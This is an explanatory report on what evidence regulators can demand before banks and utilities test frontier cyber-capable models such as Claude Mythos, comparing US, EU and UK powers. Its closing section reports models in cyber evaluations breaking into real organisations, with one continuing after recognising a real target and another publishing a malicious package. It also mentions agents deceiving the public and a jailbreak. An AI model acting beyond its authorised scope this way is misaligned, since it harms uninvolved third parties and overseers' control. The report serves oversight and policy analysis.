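# Judging whether an AI model is safe enough to test on banks and infrastructure: the evidence regulators can require before access

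## The decision to let a bank or utility test a powerful model

A critical institution is a bank, payment or settlement system, utility or other body whose failure would disrupt many others. These institutions run on large amounts of software, some of it decades old, that contains undiscovered flaws. In 2026 a handful of AI companies had models that could find such flaws and write working attacks that exploit them. Banks and governments asked for access to these models before general release so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Somebody has to decide whether to grant that access for each model and institution.

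A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code or series of steps that uses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists to fix it. Anthropic, a US company, claimed in April 2026 that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already identified thousands of zero-days across critical infrastructure. It made the claim on the web page for its early-access programme, *Project Glasswing*.

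Mythos Preview is a large language model, a system trained on text and code to write both. Anthropic did not train it specifically for hacking. The company attributes the skill to general progress, since a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find, fix and exploit its vulnerabilities. The same improvements help with both patching and attacking, as PYMNTS pointed out in *Anthropic Ready to Offer Mythos to British Banks* (2026), so access became a matter for governments.

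Developers, the companies that train models and control access to them, try to limit the danger with safeguards such as refusal training and filters, which stop a model from giving harmful answers or taking harmful actions. But a defender looking for flaws makes much the same requests as an attacker, so a bank that wants a model to find flaws well may need a version with looser safeguards than the public gets. Test access is permission for an institution to run a model on its own code, systems or data before the model is generally available. It can easily mean access to the less guarded version.

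### Two meanings of "test"

When bank executives talked of testing Mythos in 2026, they mostly meant testing the bank's security by using the model to look for weaknesses in the bank's own software. According to PYMNTS, once staff have given the model a target and a prompt, it reads the code, forms hypotheses about where the code might break, tries them against a running environment and produces a complete exploit, with no further human input. Banks have bought similar work from human specialists for years. The most demanding form of this work is the threat-led penetration test, an authorised simulated attack on an institution's live systems, modelled on real attackers.

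In an operational trial, the bank tests the model itself by giving it a job, such as matching payments, answering customers or changing code, and checking whether it does the job well and follows its instructions. The model acts as an agent, meaning it is connected to tools that let it take actions such as running code or sending requests. The tools, workflows and controls around a model make up its harness, which determines what the model can see and do. One harness might provide a read-only copy of some source code, while another provides live network passwords. Evidence about the model in the first harness is of little use for judging it in the second.

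A security test gives the bank a list of its own weak points and instructions for exploiting them. Outside companies may also hold copies, because Glasswing participants use the model through Anthropic's service or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If the list leaks before the bank finishes its repairs, which can take a long time, the test will have helped the attacker. Allison Sagraves, formerly chief data officer of M&T Bank, says in *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) that most institutions "have nothing built to absorb this volume" of findings and no one clearly responsible for how fast fixes happen. Trying an exploit on a live payment system could also stop payments.

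The risks of an operational trial are harder to see. The agent holds real credentials, so its mistakes go through as genuine transactions. An outsider may also be able to steer it with instructions hidden in an email or document it reads. Either can happen even if the bank's software has no undiscovered flaws.

The two uses overlap, because a model that hunts for flaws is also an agent. A bank that uses Mythos as a scanner is running an agent with attack skills in or near its network. Both uses therefore carry the risk of an out-of-scope action, in which the model acts against a system, person or data it was not authorised to touch. Models under test took such actions against real organisations in 2026. One defence is a stop rule, a condition fixed in advance that ends or suspends a test. Some companies will also want both uses at once. Kutler and Weldon reported that Broadridge Financial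 Solutions, a supplier to much of the finance industry, already deploys agents and joined Project Glasswing in June to apply frontier models to its own systems. A reviewer should find out which use a request covers, because permission for one is a poor guide to whether the other should be allowed.

### What the four parties know

The developer knows the model best. It runs capability evaluations, which test what a model can do when it tries, and propensity evaluations, which test what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. Both can be unreliable because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem called evaluation awareness. Anthropic published its results for Mythos Preview in a 244-page model card, a document on a model's abilities and safety testing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had never before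 published a model card for a model it was not selling.

The developer lacks knowledge of the bank. Bloomberg noted in *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) that none of the examples Anthropic gave at launch related specifically to financial institutions. The closest was a browser attack that let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. The developer also has a product to sell, so its assurances need some outside check.

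An AI security institute, a government body that tests advanced models, can supply part of that check. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They see models from several developers and can compare them. After AISI tested Mythos, the British government called it "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed" in an open letter of 15 April, quoted in a Reuters report in the Gulf Times. But an institute needs the developer to hand over the model, and it has no particular knowledge of any one bank's network. Evidence that a model is a strong attacker also does not show whether it would stay inside a given test site.

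The supervisor is the authority that oversees a critical institution, such as a central bank or energy regulator. It knows the institution and, more usefully, how institutions depend on one another. The US Federal Reserve, for example, has a network of examiners with deep knowledge of banking operations. In 2026, supervisors mostly lacked knowledge of the model. The Gulf Times reported that in April European supervisors were asking banks whether they understood the threat and could respond to it, and were assessing Mythos through their existing processes for cyber resilience. Those processes produce information about banks but hardly any about Mythos. What a supervisor can demand from a developer depends on its powers, which differ between countries.

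The remaining party is the institution, whose engineers know which old machine settles the payments, which suppliers' code it depends on and what they can safely switch off on a Sunday. Without test access, they do not know what the model would find in their systems. In a Reuters interview quoted in *Banks worried*, Michael Theurer of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, complained that banks could not test "which vulnerabilities it is capable of identifying".

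The evidence for a decision is therefore spread across four places. A safety case can bring it together in a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Some of that evidence will be clean runs, meaning test runs in which the harmful event testers were looking for did not occur. The developer can count clean runs in its own laboratory, but only the institution can say how closely that laboratory resembles its network.

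### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but, instead of releasing it generally, offered it as a "gated research preview" through Project Glasswing. The project was meant to let defenders secure important software before similar models spread. Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and a single bank, JPMorgan Chase. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and promised to share what it learned with the wider industry.

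On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to the Treasury, including those of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg it was meant to make sure the banks knew of the risk from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Powell's presence signalled a worry about the whole financial system. Three days later Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold back public release "until our officials have figured everything out", but he did not say what they had to figure out.

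US banks got access quickly. By about 20 April, the chief executives of Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs had confirmed to investors that their banks had the model, and unnamed sources told Reuters that Bank of America and Citigroup had it too. Some banks without it asked whether JPMorgan had received an advantage. No senior European banking or regulatory source in the same Gulf Times report knew of a European institution with access.

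Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, promised British banks access to Mythos in "the next week", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank cyber teams on red alert as Anthropic promises them Mythos*. She said the company had deliberately started with a small cohort to learn from what it found in a contained and controlled way. Anthropic also planned to offer the model to banks in the European Union soon, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026). One source expected this within a few days and another within days or weeks, with checks that the rollout was safe, according to Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos, modelul AI al Anthropic*.

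European officials did not want to depend on the company's timetable. On 21 April, Bundesbank President Joachim Nagel called for all relevant institutions to have access "to avoid competitive distortions", Bloomberg reported in *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). Theurer wanted the European Commission and national governments to make an official request to the company, "or rather the United States", as he corrected himself in an interview carried by StratNews Global (*EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos*). The Commission had by then received a technical briefing from Anthropic and was looking for a way to let European banks and companies test their resilience with the model, according to Banking Exchange's *EU presses Anthropic for access to Mythos as cyber concerns grow*.

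Theurer's correction also held in Japan, where banks sought access to Mythos through the US government. Officials of the country's three largest banks met Bessent on 12 May, and the American side signalled that it would look favourably on access, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. An unnamed source with direct knowledge expected the banks to have the model in about two weeks, according to CNA's *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks*, but this forecast does not establish that they got it.

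On 29 May Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England and head of the international Financial Stability Board, said that British banks still had no access, six weeks after White's promise. He told Bloomberg TV that Anthropic was willing, but the matter had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration". CNA, which carried his remarks, noted that Anthropic had clashed with the administration over military use of its AI. Bailey argued that no country could protect its own banks alone because banks are so interconnected. A bank that has repaired its software can still lose money when a counterparty that never had the model goes down. But some security experts had told Reuters that fears of unfettered hacking with Mythos were overstated.

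In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join Glasswing, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. By then it also had successor models, Mythos 5 and a more constrained version called Fable 5. That same month, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, so American customers lost access too. Ingham (2026) reported in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* that Downing Street lobbied the White House for an exemption.

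Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* reports that the government's reason was a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. The article is a Russian-language retelling of a Financial Times report, so it is a weak source for this detail. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to regain access on 26 June, after determining that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. He lifted the controls on 30 June, subject to negotiated conditions, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

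Euro zone banks still had no access to the model on 7 July, when the European Central Bank gave them until 31 October to submit plans for defending against AI-enabled attacks. The ECB told them to put internet-facing systems first, fix problems faster and strengthen monitoring, according to CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. Harriet Rees, the British finance ministry's adviser on AI in banking, told Reuters that a very small number of banks in Britain had the model by mid-July, mainly the UK operations of US lenders (Cyprus Mail, *UK banks face cybersecurity risks amid restricted access to Anthropic’s Mythos*, 2026). The big British lenders had no timetable for access, although Anthropic said it had begun to roll out Mythos 5 abroad in coordination with the US government.

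The reports do not support a firm date of access for most banks outside the United States. Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, and according to Minval Politika it went first only to vetted American organisations. On 15 October Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, called AI a "systemic risk" to financial infrastructure. CNA's *Banks need 'bare metal' recovery in face of AI risks* reports that she proposed recovery systems entirely independent of a bank's main technology, on the assumption that some attackers will get through.

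The conditions of access are as unclear as the dates. Partners were to use the model for defence, Anthropic put its own limits on it, and after June the US government had a say in who received Mythos 5. None of the reports describes Anthropic's checks on the European rollout or any requirement that a bank show that its test site is secure.

### An argument about who, more than about what evidence

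The public dispute was mostly about who should have access to Mythos. Nagel complained about competition, Theurer about dependence on the United States, and Bailey about an American process that he could not explain. Federal Reserve Vice Chair Michelle Bowman reported in May that US banks of all sizes were concerned about access. None of them named a condition to meet before access, such as a limit on how often the model acts out of scope or an inspection of the network where a bank would run it. Rees also focused on supply, and wanted Britain to build its own models and cultivate developers in France and China.

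White's small cohort and Christian Sewing's comments were exceptions. The cohort was a loose case for learning from a small group before widening access. Sewing, chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said in April that everyone was trying to get the model but that he thought it right to limit access for now. He had something to lose by saying so, since his own bank did not have access.

The US government's conduct in June is the best counterexample. If the account of the jailbreak is right, officials reacted to evidence about the model and relented once they were satisfied with its safeguards. But Lutnick's determination, as Kutler and Weldon relay it, didn't include a way to measure "appropriate". It also concerned people who deliberately get around the safeguards. That is a separate risk from a model straying from its task on a bank's network, which doesn't depend on the user's nationality.

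Press coverage probably exaggerates the imbalance. Chief executives and central bankers talk to reporters about access, while engineers settle the terms of a test in private, and Anthropic's unpublished checks may have been thorough. Still, there was far more public argument than public evidence, and in September there was even less evidence. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI the model beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out, as ITPro reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI let AISI test its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, before releasing it the same month. British officials feared that American developers were turning protectionist. For a British bank hoping to get Mythos 5.1, the more immediate problem was that its own government's testers had not examined the model by the day of its release.

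## What regulators can demand, and from whom

A bank supervisor can order a bank to hand over documents, change its controls or stop an activity. It usually has no such power over the developer, which holds most of the evidence about the model. The supervisor can ask the bank for that evidence, and the bank may then have to get it from the developer by contract. Otherwise, the supervisor depends on another authority that has power over the developer.

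A report due within three days of an incident comes too late to help someone decide whether a test should begin. By December 2026, none of the authorities described here had set a standard of evidence that a model must meet before a bank may test it.

### Questions to American banks

Three federal agencies supervise most US banks: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, the Federal Reserve, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. In October 2026 they were questioning banks of all sizes about advanced AI, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The agencies wanted to know:

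- what limits a bank places on its AI systems
- how it monitors and approves their actions
- whether it can track and audit an agent's decisions
- what stops an agent from exceeding its authority
- whether humans remain involved in key decisions
- how the bank can shut an autonomous system down.

A bank can answer most of this from its own records, because it grants the permissions and keeps the logs. It is harder for the bank to say what stops an agent from exceeding its authority. The bank can describe its barriers, but the developer's propensity and capability evaluations address how often the agent will try to get past them and how good it is at doing so. A bank without its own test results can only repeat what the developer told it about those two points.

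Federal examiners have broad powers to inspect a bank's affairs, so a bank can't easily refuse to answer their questions. But regulators had not told banks which answers would be good enough. Reuters' sources said the agencies were still gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do.

Model-risk guidance, the most obvious source for a standard, covers how banks should check the models they rely on, such as credit scores, but it excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI. The three agencies left these out when they revised the guidance on 17 April 2026, ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The OCC explained that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

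Banks' use of these tools is still subject to general expectations for risk management and governance, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Those expectations are much vaguer than the revised guidance, and even that guidance has little force of its own. According to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026), the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but must connect poor risk management with an unsafe practice or a breach of law. The absence of a validation report for Mythos from a bank's files is therefore not in itself a violation.

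On 4 November, the OCC issued a framework for examiners on generative and agentic AI, which the federal government by then called "super intelligence". National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists its six headings as purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Examiners may consider whether a bank restricts what an AI system can access, keeps records detailed enough to reconstruct the system's actions, and can suspend it or reverse the harm. But the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC told examiners not to expect banks to assess themselves against it.

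The OCC's framework ranks AI systems by the harm they could cause. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers, from tools under full human control with no sensitive data up to partly or fully autonomous systems that could seriously harm customers or the bank. A simple agent that can start transactions may rank above a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This approach works well for an operational trial, where a system's permissions largely determine the damage it could do, but less well for a security test. A model confined to a copy of the bank's source code can't start a transaction, but if it is good enough at breaking out of the test environment, its formal permissions are a poor guide to what it could reach.

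According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC also recognised that a single validation may not be enough for a system that changes through updates, new prompts or a supplier's modifications. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 in under five months, so a bank's assessment of the April model would have been out of date by September.

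### Getting developer evidence through the contract

The three agencies' 2023 guidance on third-party relationships does not have the same gap, because it covers suppliers of any technology. It calls for banks to investigate a supplier before signing a contract, which makes it one of the few American expectations that apply before access. But it is not binding, and it was not written with out-of-scope actions in mind.

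PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports that the law firm Polsinelli advises banks to find out which models and providers are behind a product. The firm also recommends negotiating contract terms that cover audit rights, notice of material changes and incidents, cooperation with investigations, and liability for unauthorised actions. With those terms, a bank could get the developer's evidence when a supervisor asked for it. However, this is one firm's advice, and developers don't have to agree to the terms. A bank waiting for a scarce model is also in a poor position to insist on them. A supervisor could strengthen the bank's position by making clear that it will object to any test without such terms, because a developer that refused them would then lose the customer.

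The Bank Service Company Act, an older law, lets American agencies directly examine some companies that perform services for banks, much as if the bank had done the work itself. Congress wrote the Act's list of services around bookkeeping and similar clerical functions, so a developer could argue that searching for software flaws is not covered.

### The ECB's letter

On 7 July Claudia Buch, chair of the European Central Bank's Supervisory Board, sent written demands to the 110 banks the ECB directly supervises, Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) reported. These include the euro-area subsidiaries of JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, according to Pape, in *ECB tells banks*, so groups that already had Mythos in the United States also had to reply.

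In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) required each bank to assess the changing threat and submit an action plan by 31 October, with resources, responsibilities and deadlines. Most of the letter concerns defence against models that other people use. Banks are to patch faster, monitor more closely, check their suppliers and replace obsolete systems.

Under one passage in the annex, a bank may run AI-based tools itself to scan for vulnerabilities, provided it first assesses the benefits and risks thoroughly and keeps adequate safeguards and human oversight. A reviewer of test access needs the assessment to come before deployment, as it does here. But Buch offered the annex's specific actions "for consideration". She did not define a thorough assessment or name any evidence that a bank should obtain from the developer, so a bank could satisfy the wording with a memo summarising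 Anthropic's model card.

The letter also covers suppliers. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* highlights the need for assurance about how prepared technology suppliers are. In Buch's text, that means readiness for a flood of newly discovered flaws and patches. She did not raise the separate question of whether a supplied model might itself attack something.

The letter rests on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that binds financial firms. Under DORA, when a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, its contract must give both the bank and the supervisor rights to inspect and audit. This gives European supervisors a stronger position than their American counterparts, who can only encourage such clauses. The weakness is that the requirement applies only to suppliers supporting such functions, and a developer could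 argue, perhaps correctly, that a four-week trial on copied code doesn't support one.

Under DORA, authorities must also validate the scope of major financial firms' threat-led penetration tests before they begin. If a bank wanted to use a frontier model as the attacker in such a test, the authority would see the plan first. In 2026 the banks' lobby group AFME asked the ECB to postpone these tests and on-site inspections because this work needed the same specialists who were preparing for frontier AI. The ECB moved its annual IT risk questionnaire from September to February 2027 and promised to consider other changes case by case. Staff time limits how much evidence any supervisor can ask for, even when it has ample legal powers.

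If a bank's controls are poor, the ECB can order it to strengthen them or to limit an activity that carries too much risk. It could therefore stop a euro-area bank from running a test, but it could not make Anthropic explain the model's behaviour so that the test might go ahead. By October, according to one of Reuters' sources, supervisors were asking euro-zone banks to map where they and their suppliers used AI and to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. Some firms still had significant gaps.

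Rules for utilities also place the duty on the operator. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires large energy and water companies, among others, to manage the security risks in their supply chains, and national authorities can inspect these companies and demand evidence from them.

### British expectations of banks

In Britain, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct, issued a joint statement in May. The version published by the FCA is addressed to regulated firms and to financial market infrastructures such as payment systems. The authorities say that boards should understand frontier AI, and that firms should fix vulnerabilities faster, manage suppliers, limit access to their networks and recover quickly. They add in a footnote that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. The statement is about surviving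 an attack by a frontier model and contains little about what evidence a bank should collect if it wants to run such a model itself.

British model-risk rules are a better starting point than the American ones. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, covers how banks should manage their models in its supervisory statement SS1/23, and it has discussed AI under that heading. In October 2025 it met risk officers from 21 firms to discuss validation, explainability and oversight of models from outside suppliers, according to QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services*. A supervisor can therefore ask how a bank validated a third-party language model without first arguing about whether the rules cover it, though the bank still has to find the evidence.

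Khaleej Times reports that British and American supervisors were asking banks to use frontier AI to find flaws and speed up patching, and that the British authorities meant to work with industry rather than add requirements. Banks are therefore under pressure to obtain a model before anyone has told them what they should know about it.

### Britain's regime for critical suppliers

Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets financial regulators deal directly with certain bank suppliers. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The Bank of England, PRA and FCA can then gather information from the company, assess its resilience, and make and enforce rules for it (National Law Review, *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*). The company must also manage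 risks to its critical services and keep regulators informed during major incidents (Bank of England, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties*, 2026).

In July, the Treasury designated its first four critical third parties, the European or British arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them.

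The regulators have some indirect reach, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Mythos and Broadridge uses frontier models on its own systems. They could ask Broadridge how it keeps such a model away from the services that British finance depends on. But they oversee only those services, not the rest of the companies' operations. Their oversight probably doesn't extend to asking Amazon for the results of Anthropic's propensity evaluations, which Amazon may not have.

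The House of Commons Treasury Committee has suggested that the government may need to designate specific AI firms under the critical third parties regime as their use in finance grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. Designation would help with models that banks already depend on, but it suits early access poorly, because British banks cannot depend on a model they have not yet used. The regime covers supplier failures, whereas a test on a bank's network can go wrong even when the supplier's service is working.

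The EU has a parallel scheme under DORA, which had 19 designated suppliers by July 2026. It too covers suppliers the financial system already relies on.

### EU powers over developers

The European Commission has the strongest powers over developers. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models (models usable for many tasks). Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

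A developer can show that it complies by following the Commission's Code of Practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. Signatories give the AI Office a model report, which covers the systemic risks the developer identified, how it tested for them and why it considers them acceptable. The developer must consider cyber offence and loss of control, among other risks. The report is normally due by the time the developer places the model on the EU market, but the Code allows a short delay if it supplies an interim version.

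Supplying a model to a European bank for use probably counts as placing it on the market, even in a limited preview. If so, the AI Office should have the report at about the moment the bank gets access. No other arrangement described here comes as close to requiring evidence before a test, but it has two weaknesses for a bank supervisor. First, the report goes to the AI Office, which must protect confidential information, and the ECB has no automatic right to read it. Second, the Act applies to models on the European market, so it gives the Commission little power over a model that a developer keeps out of Europe, as Anthropic largely did with Mythos for much of 2026.

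The Act also requires developers to give documentation on a model's capabilities and limitations to companies that intend to build it into their own AI systems. A bank that builds an agent on the model could ask for that documentation, though it is far less detailed than the model report.

The Act's rules for high-risk uses, which the EU has postponed to December 2027, will add less than their name suggests. They cover AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. They could apply to a model that helps balance the grid, but probably not to one that scans a power company's code for flaws, because the Act's recitals exclude components meant solely for cybersecurity.

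### Washington and the states

American developers let CAISI test models before release by agreement, and no general federal law requires it. An executive order of June 2026 combined AI innovation with security but rejected "overly burdensome regulation", according to Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026). On 29 September President Trump announced an accord with leading AI companies. The National's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to voluntary standards and independent auditors, and said they would work to keep their tools from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways". Whether they succeed is close to what a bank would want to know, but the accord is voluntary, so a supervisor cannot use it to obtain an auditor's findings. It is also unclear how far anyone should rely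 on those findings.

The federal government can still act forcefully when it chooses, as it did in June over Mythos 5. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute called this "vibe policymaking". In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (2026), he argued that the country had no reliable way to measure the risk of frontier models, no agreed process for acting on it and no institution set up to do either.

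States have put more duties into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they deploy a new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

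Whether a bank gets the California report before testing a model depends on the kind of test. Under the Act, giving a model to someone mainly so they can evaluate it does not count as deployment. An operational trial might therefore go ahead without a report, but a security test, in which the bank uses the model to examine the bank's own code, looks more like deployment. The Act also defines an incident narrowly, mostly requiring death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about, so an agent could break into a company during a test without its developer having to report it to California.

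New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to have safety frameworks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It creates an office to administer these requirements within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises state-chartered banks. One agency will therefore deal with both the bank and the developer, which is an unusual advantage if its bank supervisors and the new office share information. Illinois also has a measure aimed at developers, SB 315. A supervisor there should check whether it gives the state any evidence before a model's release, since incident reports come too late to inform a decision on access.

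### Bailey's case for testing first

Andrew Bailey has pressed for better evidence in two roles. In one, as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 jurisdictions, he wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors at the end of August. He asked governments to support safe and responsible model release "as a priority" (FSB, 2026). He wrote that the risks "will not respect national borders" (quoted in Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). The FSB cannot compel governments or developers to do any of this.

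A month later, as Governor of the Bank of England, Bailey set out an order of priorities in the essay *Frontier AI and the question of governance*. He wrote that when models help to improve themselves and people have no way to intervene, the process resembles "a closed loop in which the model progressively governs itself" (Ingham, 2026, *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*). People need to know how a model behaves in order to intervene, so he would start with rigorous testing before and after deployment. He also thought regulators should use lessons from incidents and near misses to establish "credible points of intervention". A formal framework may come later, he wrote, but regulation is "not, in my view, the right place to start".

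That order makes sense because a rule needs something to measure, and a legislature that fixed a pass mark in 2026 might have chosen a test that the next model could recognise or that measured the wrong thing. Bailey also expected tests to turn up surprises, and saw those as the reason for testing, not as a sign that it had failed.

One argument for binding rules is that developers can decline voluntary requests. The Mail & Guardian article argues that voluntary commitments alone cannot contain systems that have more autonomy, more tools and some capacity to improve themselves. It takes seriously the concerns that large companies want rules to entrench themselves and that bad rules would slow useful products, but argues that neither is a sufficient reason to have no rules. Critics quoted by The National also want binding law, but their concern is AI in weapons, which has little bearing on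 testing a model at a bank.

Better evidence for this side came from Britain in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. Bailey's plan requires testers to have the model, but nobody in Britain could require Anthropic to provide it. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the British government was meanwhile struggling to agree on how far its rules should go.

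A law could reconcile the two positions by requiring developers to give an AI security institute the model and their own test results before any critical institution gets access, and setting the pass mark later. This would make Bailey's testing possible without fixing standards too soon. The serious objection is that a developer could respond by denying the country access. British banks were already waiting behind American ones, and a duty that only Britain imposed might lengthen the wait. The duty would work better if several large markets adopted it together, which is presumably why Bailey took the matter to the G20.

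### The powers side by side

The table gives the position in December 2026, except for New York, whose law takes effect the following month.

| Authority | Addressee | What it can compel | What it cannot compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC | US banks | Answers, records and correction of unsafe practices | The developer's test results, unless the bank has a contractual right to them |
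| ECB | 110 large euro-area banks | Action plans, stronger controls, limits on risky activities | Evidence directly from a developer outside DORA's audit rights |
| Bank of England, PRA and FCA | UK banks and payment systems | Information and compliance with existing resilience rules | Evidence from OpenAI or Anthropic |
| The same three British regulators | Nine critical third parties | Information on systemic services and compliance with resilience rules | Information on the rest of a supplier's business |
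| European Commission, through the AI Office | Developers with general-purpose models on the EU market | Documents, access for evaluation, restriction or withdrawal of a model, fines | Release of a model in Europe |
| AISI and CAISI | Developers that agree to testing | Nothing under the voluntary arrangements | Access to a model before its release |
| California | Large frontier developers | A published framework, a report at deployment, incident reports | State approval before a bank's test |
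| New York, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | State approval before a bank's test |
| FSB | Member governments and financial authorities | Nothing | Adoption of its recommendations |

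## How tests have themselves caused harm

To use these powers well, a supervisor needs to know which harms to ask about. In 2026, models under evaluation by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside organisations, and agents under test at AISI tried to deceive members of the public. Older accidents at factories and utilities show that tests can also do damage when no model misbehaves.

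Five types of failure account for these cases, and most cases combine several:

- Wrong boundary: the testers think the test site is closed off, or limited to certain systems, and they are mistaken.
- Model exceeding its scope: the model takes an out-of-scope action, sometimes after its own written reasoning has acknowledged the limit.
- Fragile target: ordinary testing activity stops or disturbs a system.
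- Leaked findings or data: passwords, private records or working attacks end up where others can get them.
- Late detection: harm continues or spreads because nobody notices it or nobody acts.

Evidence against one type of failure does little to rule out the others. A model that does very well on propensity tests may still attack a real company if the testers wrongly tell it that the company is part of an exercise.

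### Test sites left open to the internet

Many cyber evaluations are capture-the-flag exercises. The tester invents a company, hides data on its simulated network and asks the model to break in and retrieve it. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several developers, built such exercises for Anthropic. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

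Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three exercises in which its Claude models broke into real organisations. The most serious involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated company, it found the real website and attacked that instead. Across four such runs, it obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

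In another exercise, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely downloads new packages to scan them. The model obtained credentials from the company, which had nothing to do with the exercise, and used them to get further into its systems. In the remaining case, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. According to Anthropic, the models used only basic methods, so a model doesn't need exceptional hacking skill to cause this kind of harm.

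The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in its reasoning that it had reached a real system and carried on. Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the machines was 2026. The research model, the newest of the three, decided that its target was real and stopped. This might suggest improvement, but Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

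The models mistook real systems for a test and behaved worse, whereas the usual concern with evaluation awareness is that models behave better when they recognize a test. A bank that tells a model that a live system is an exercise may therefore remove one restraint on the model's behavior.

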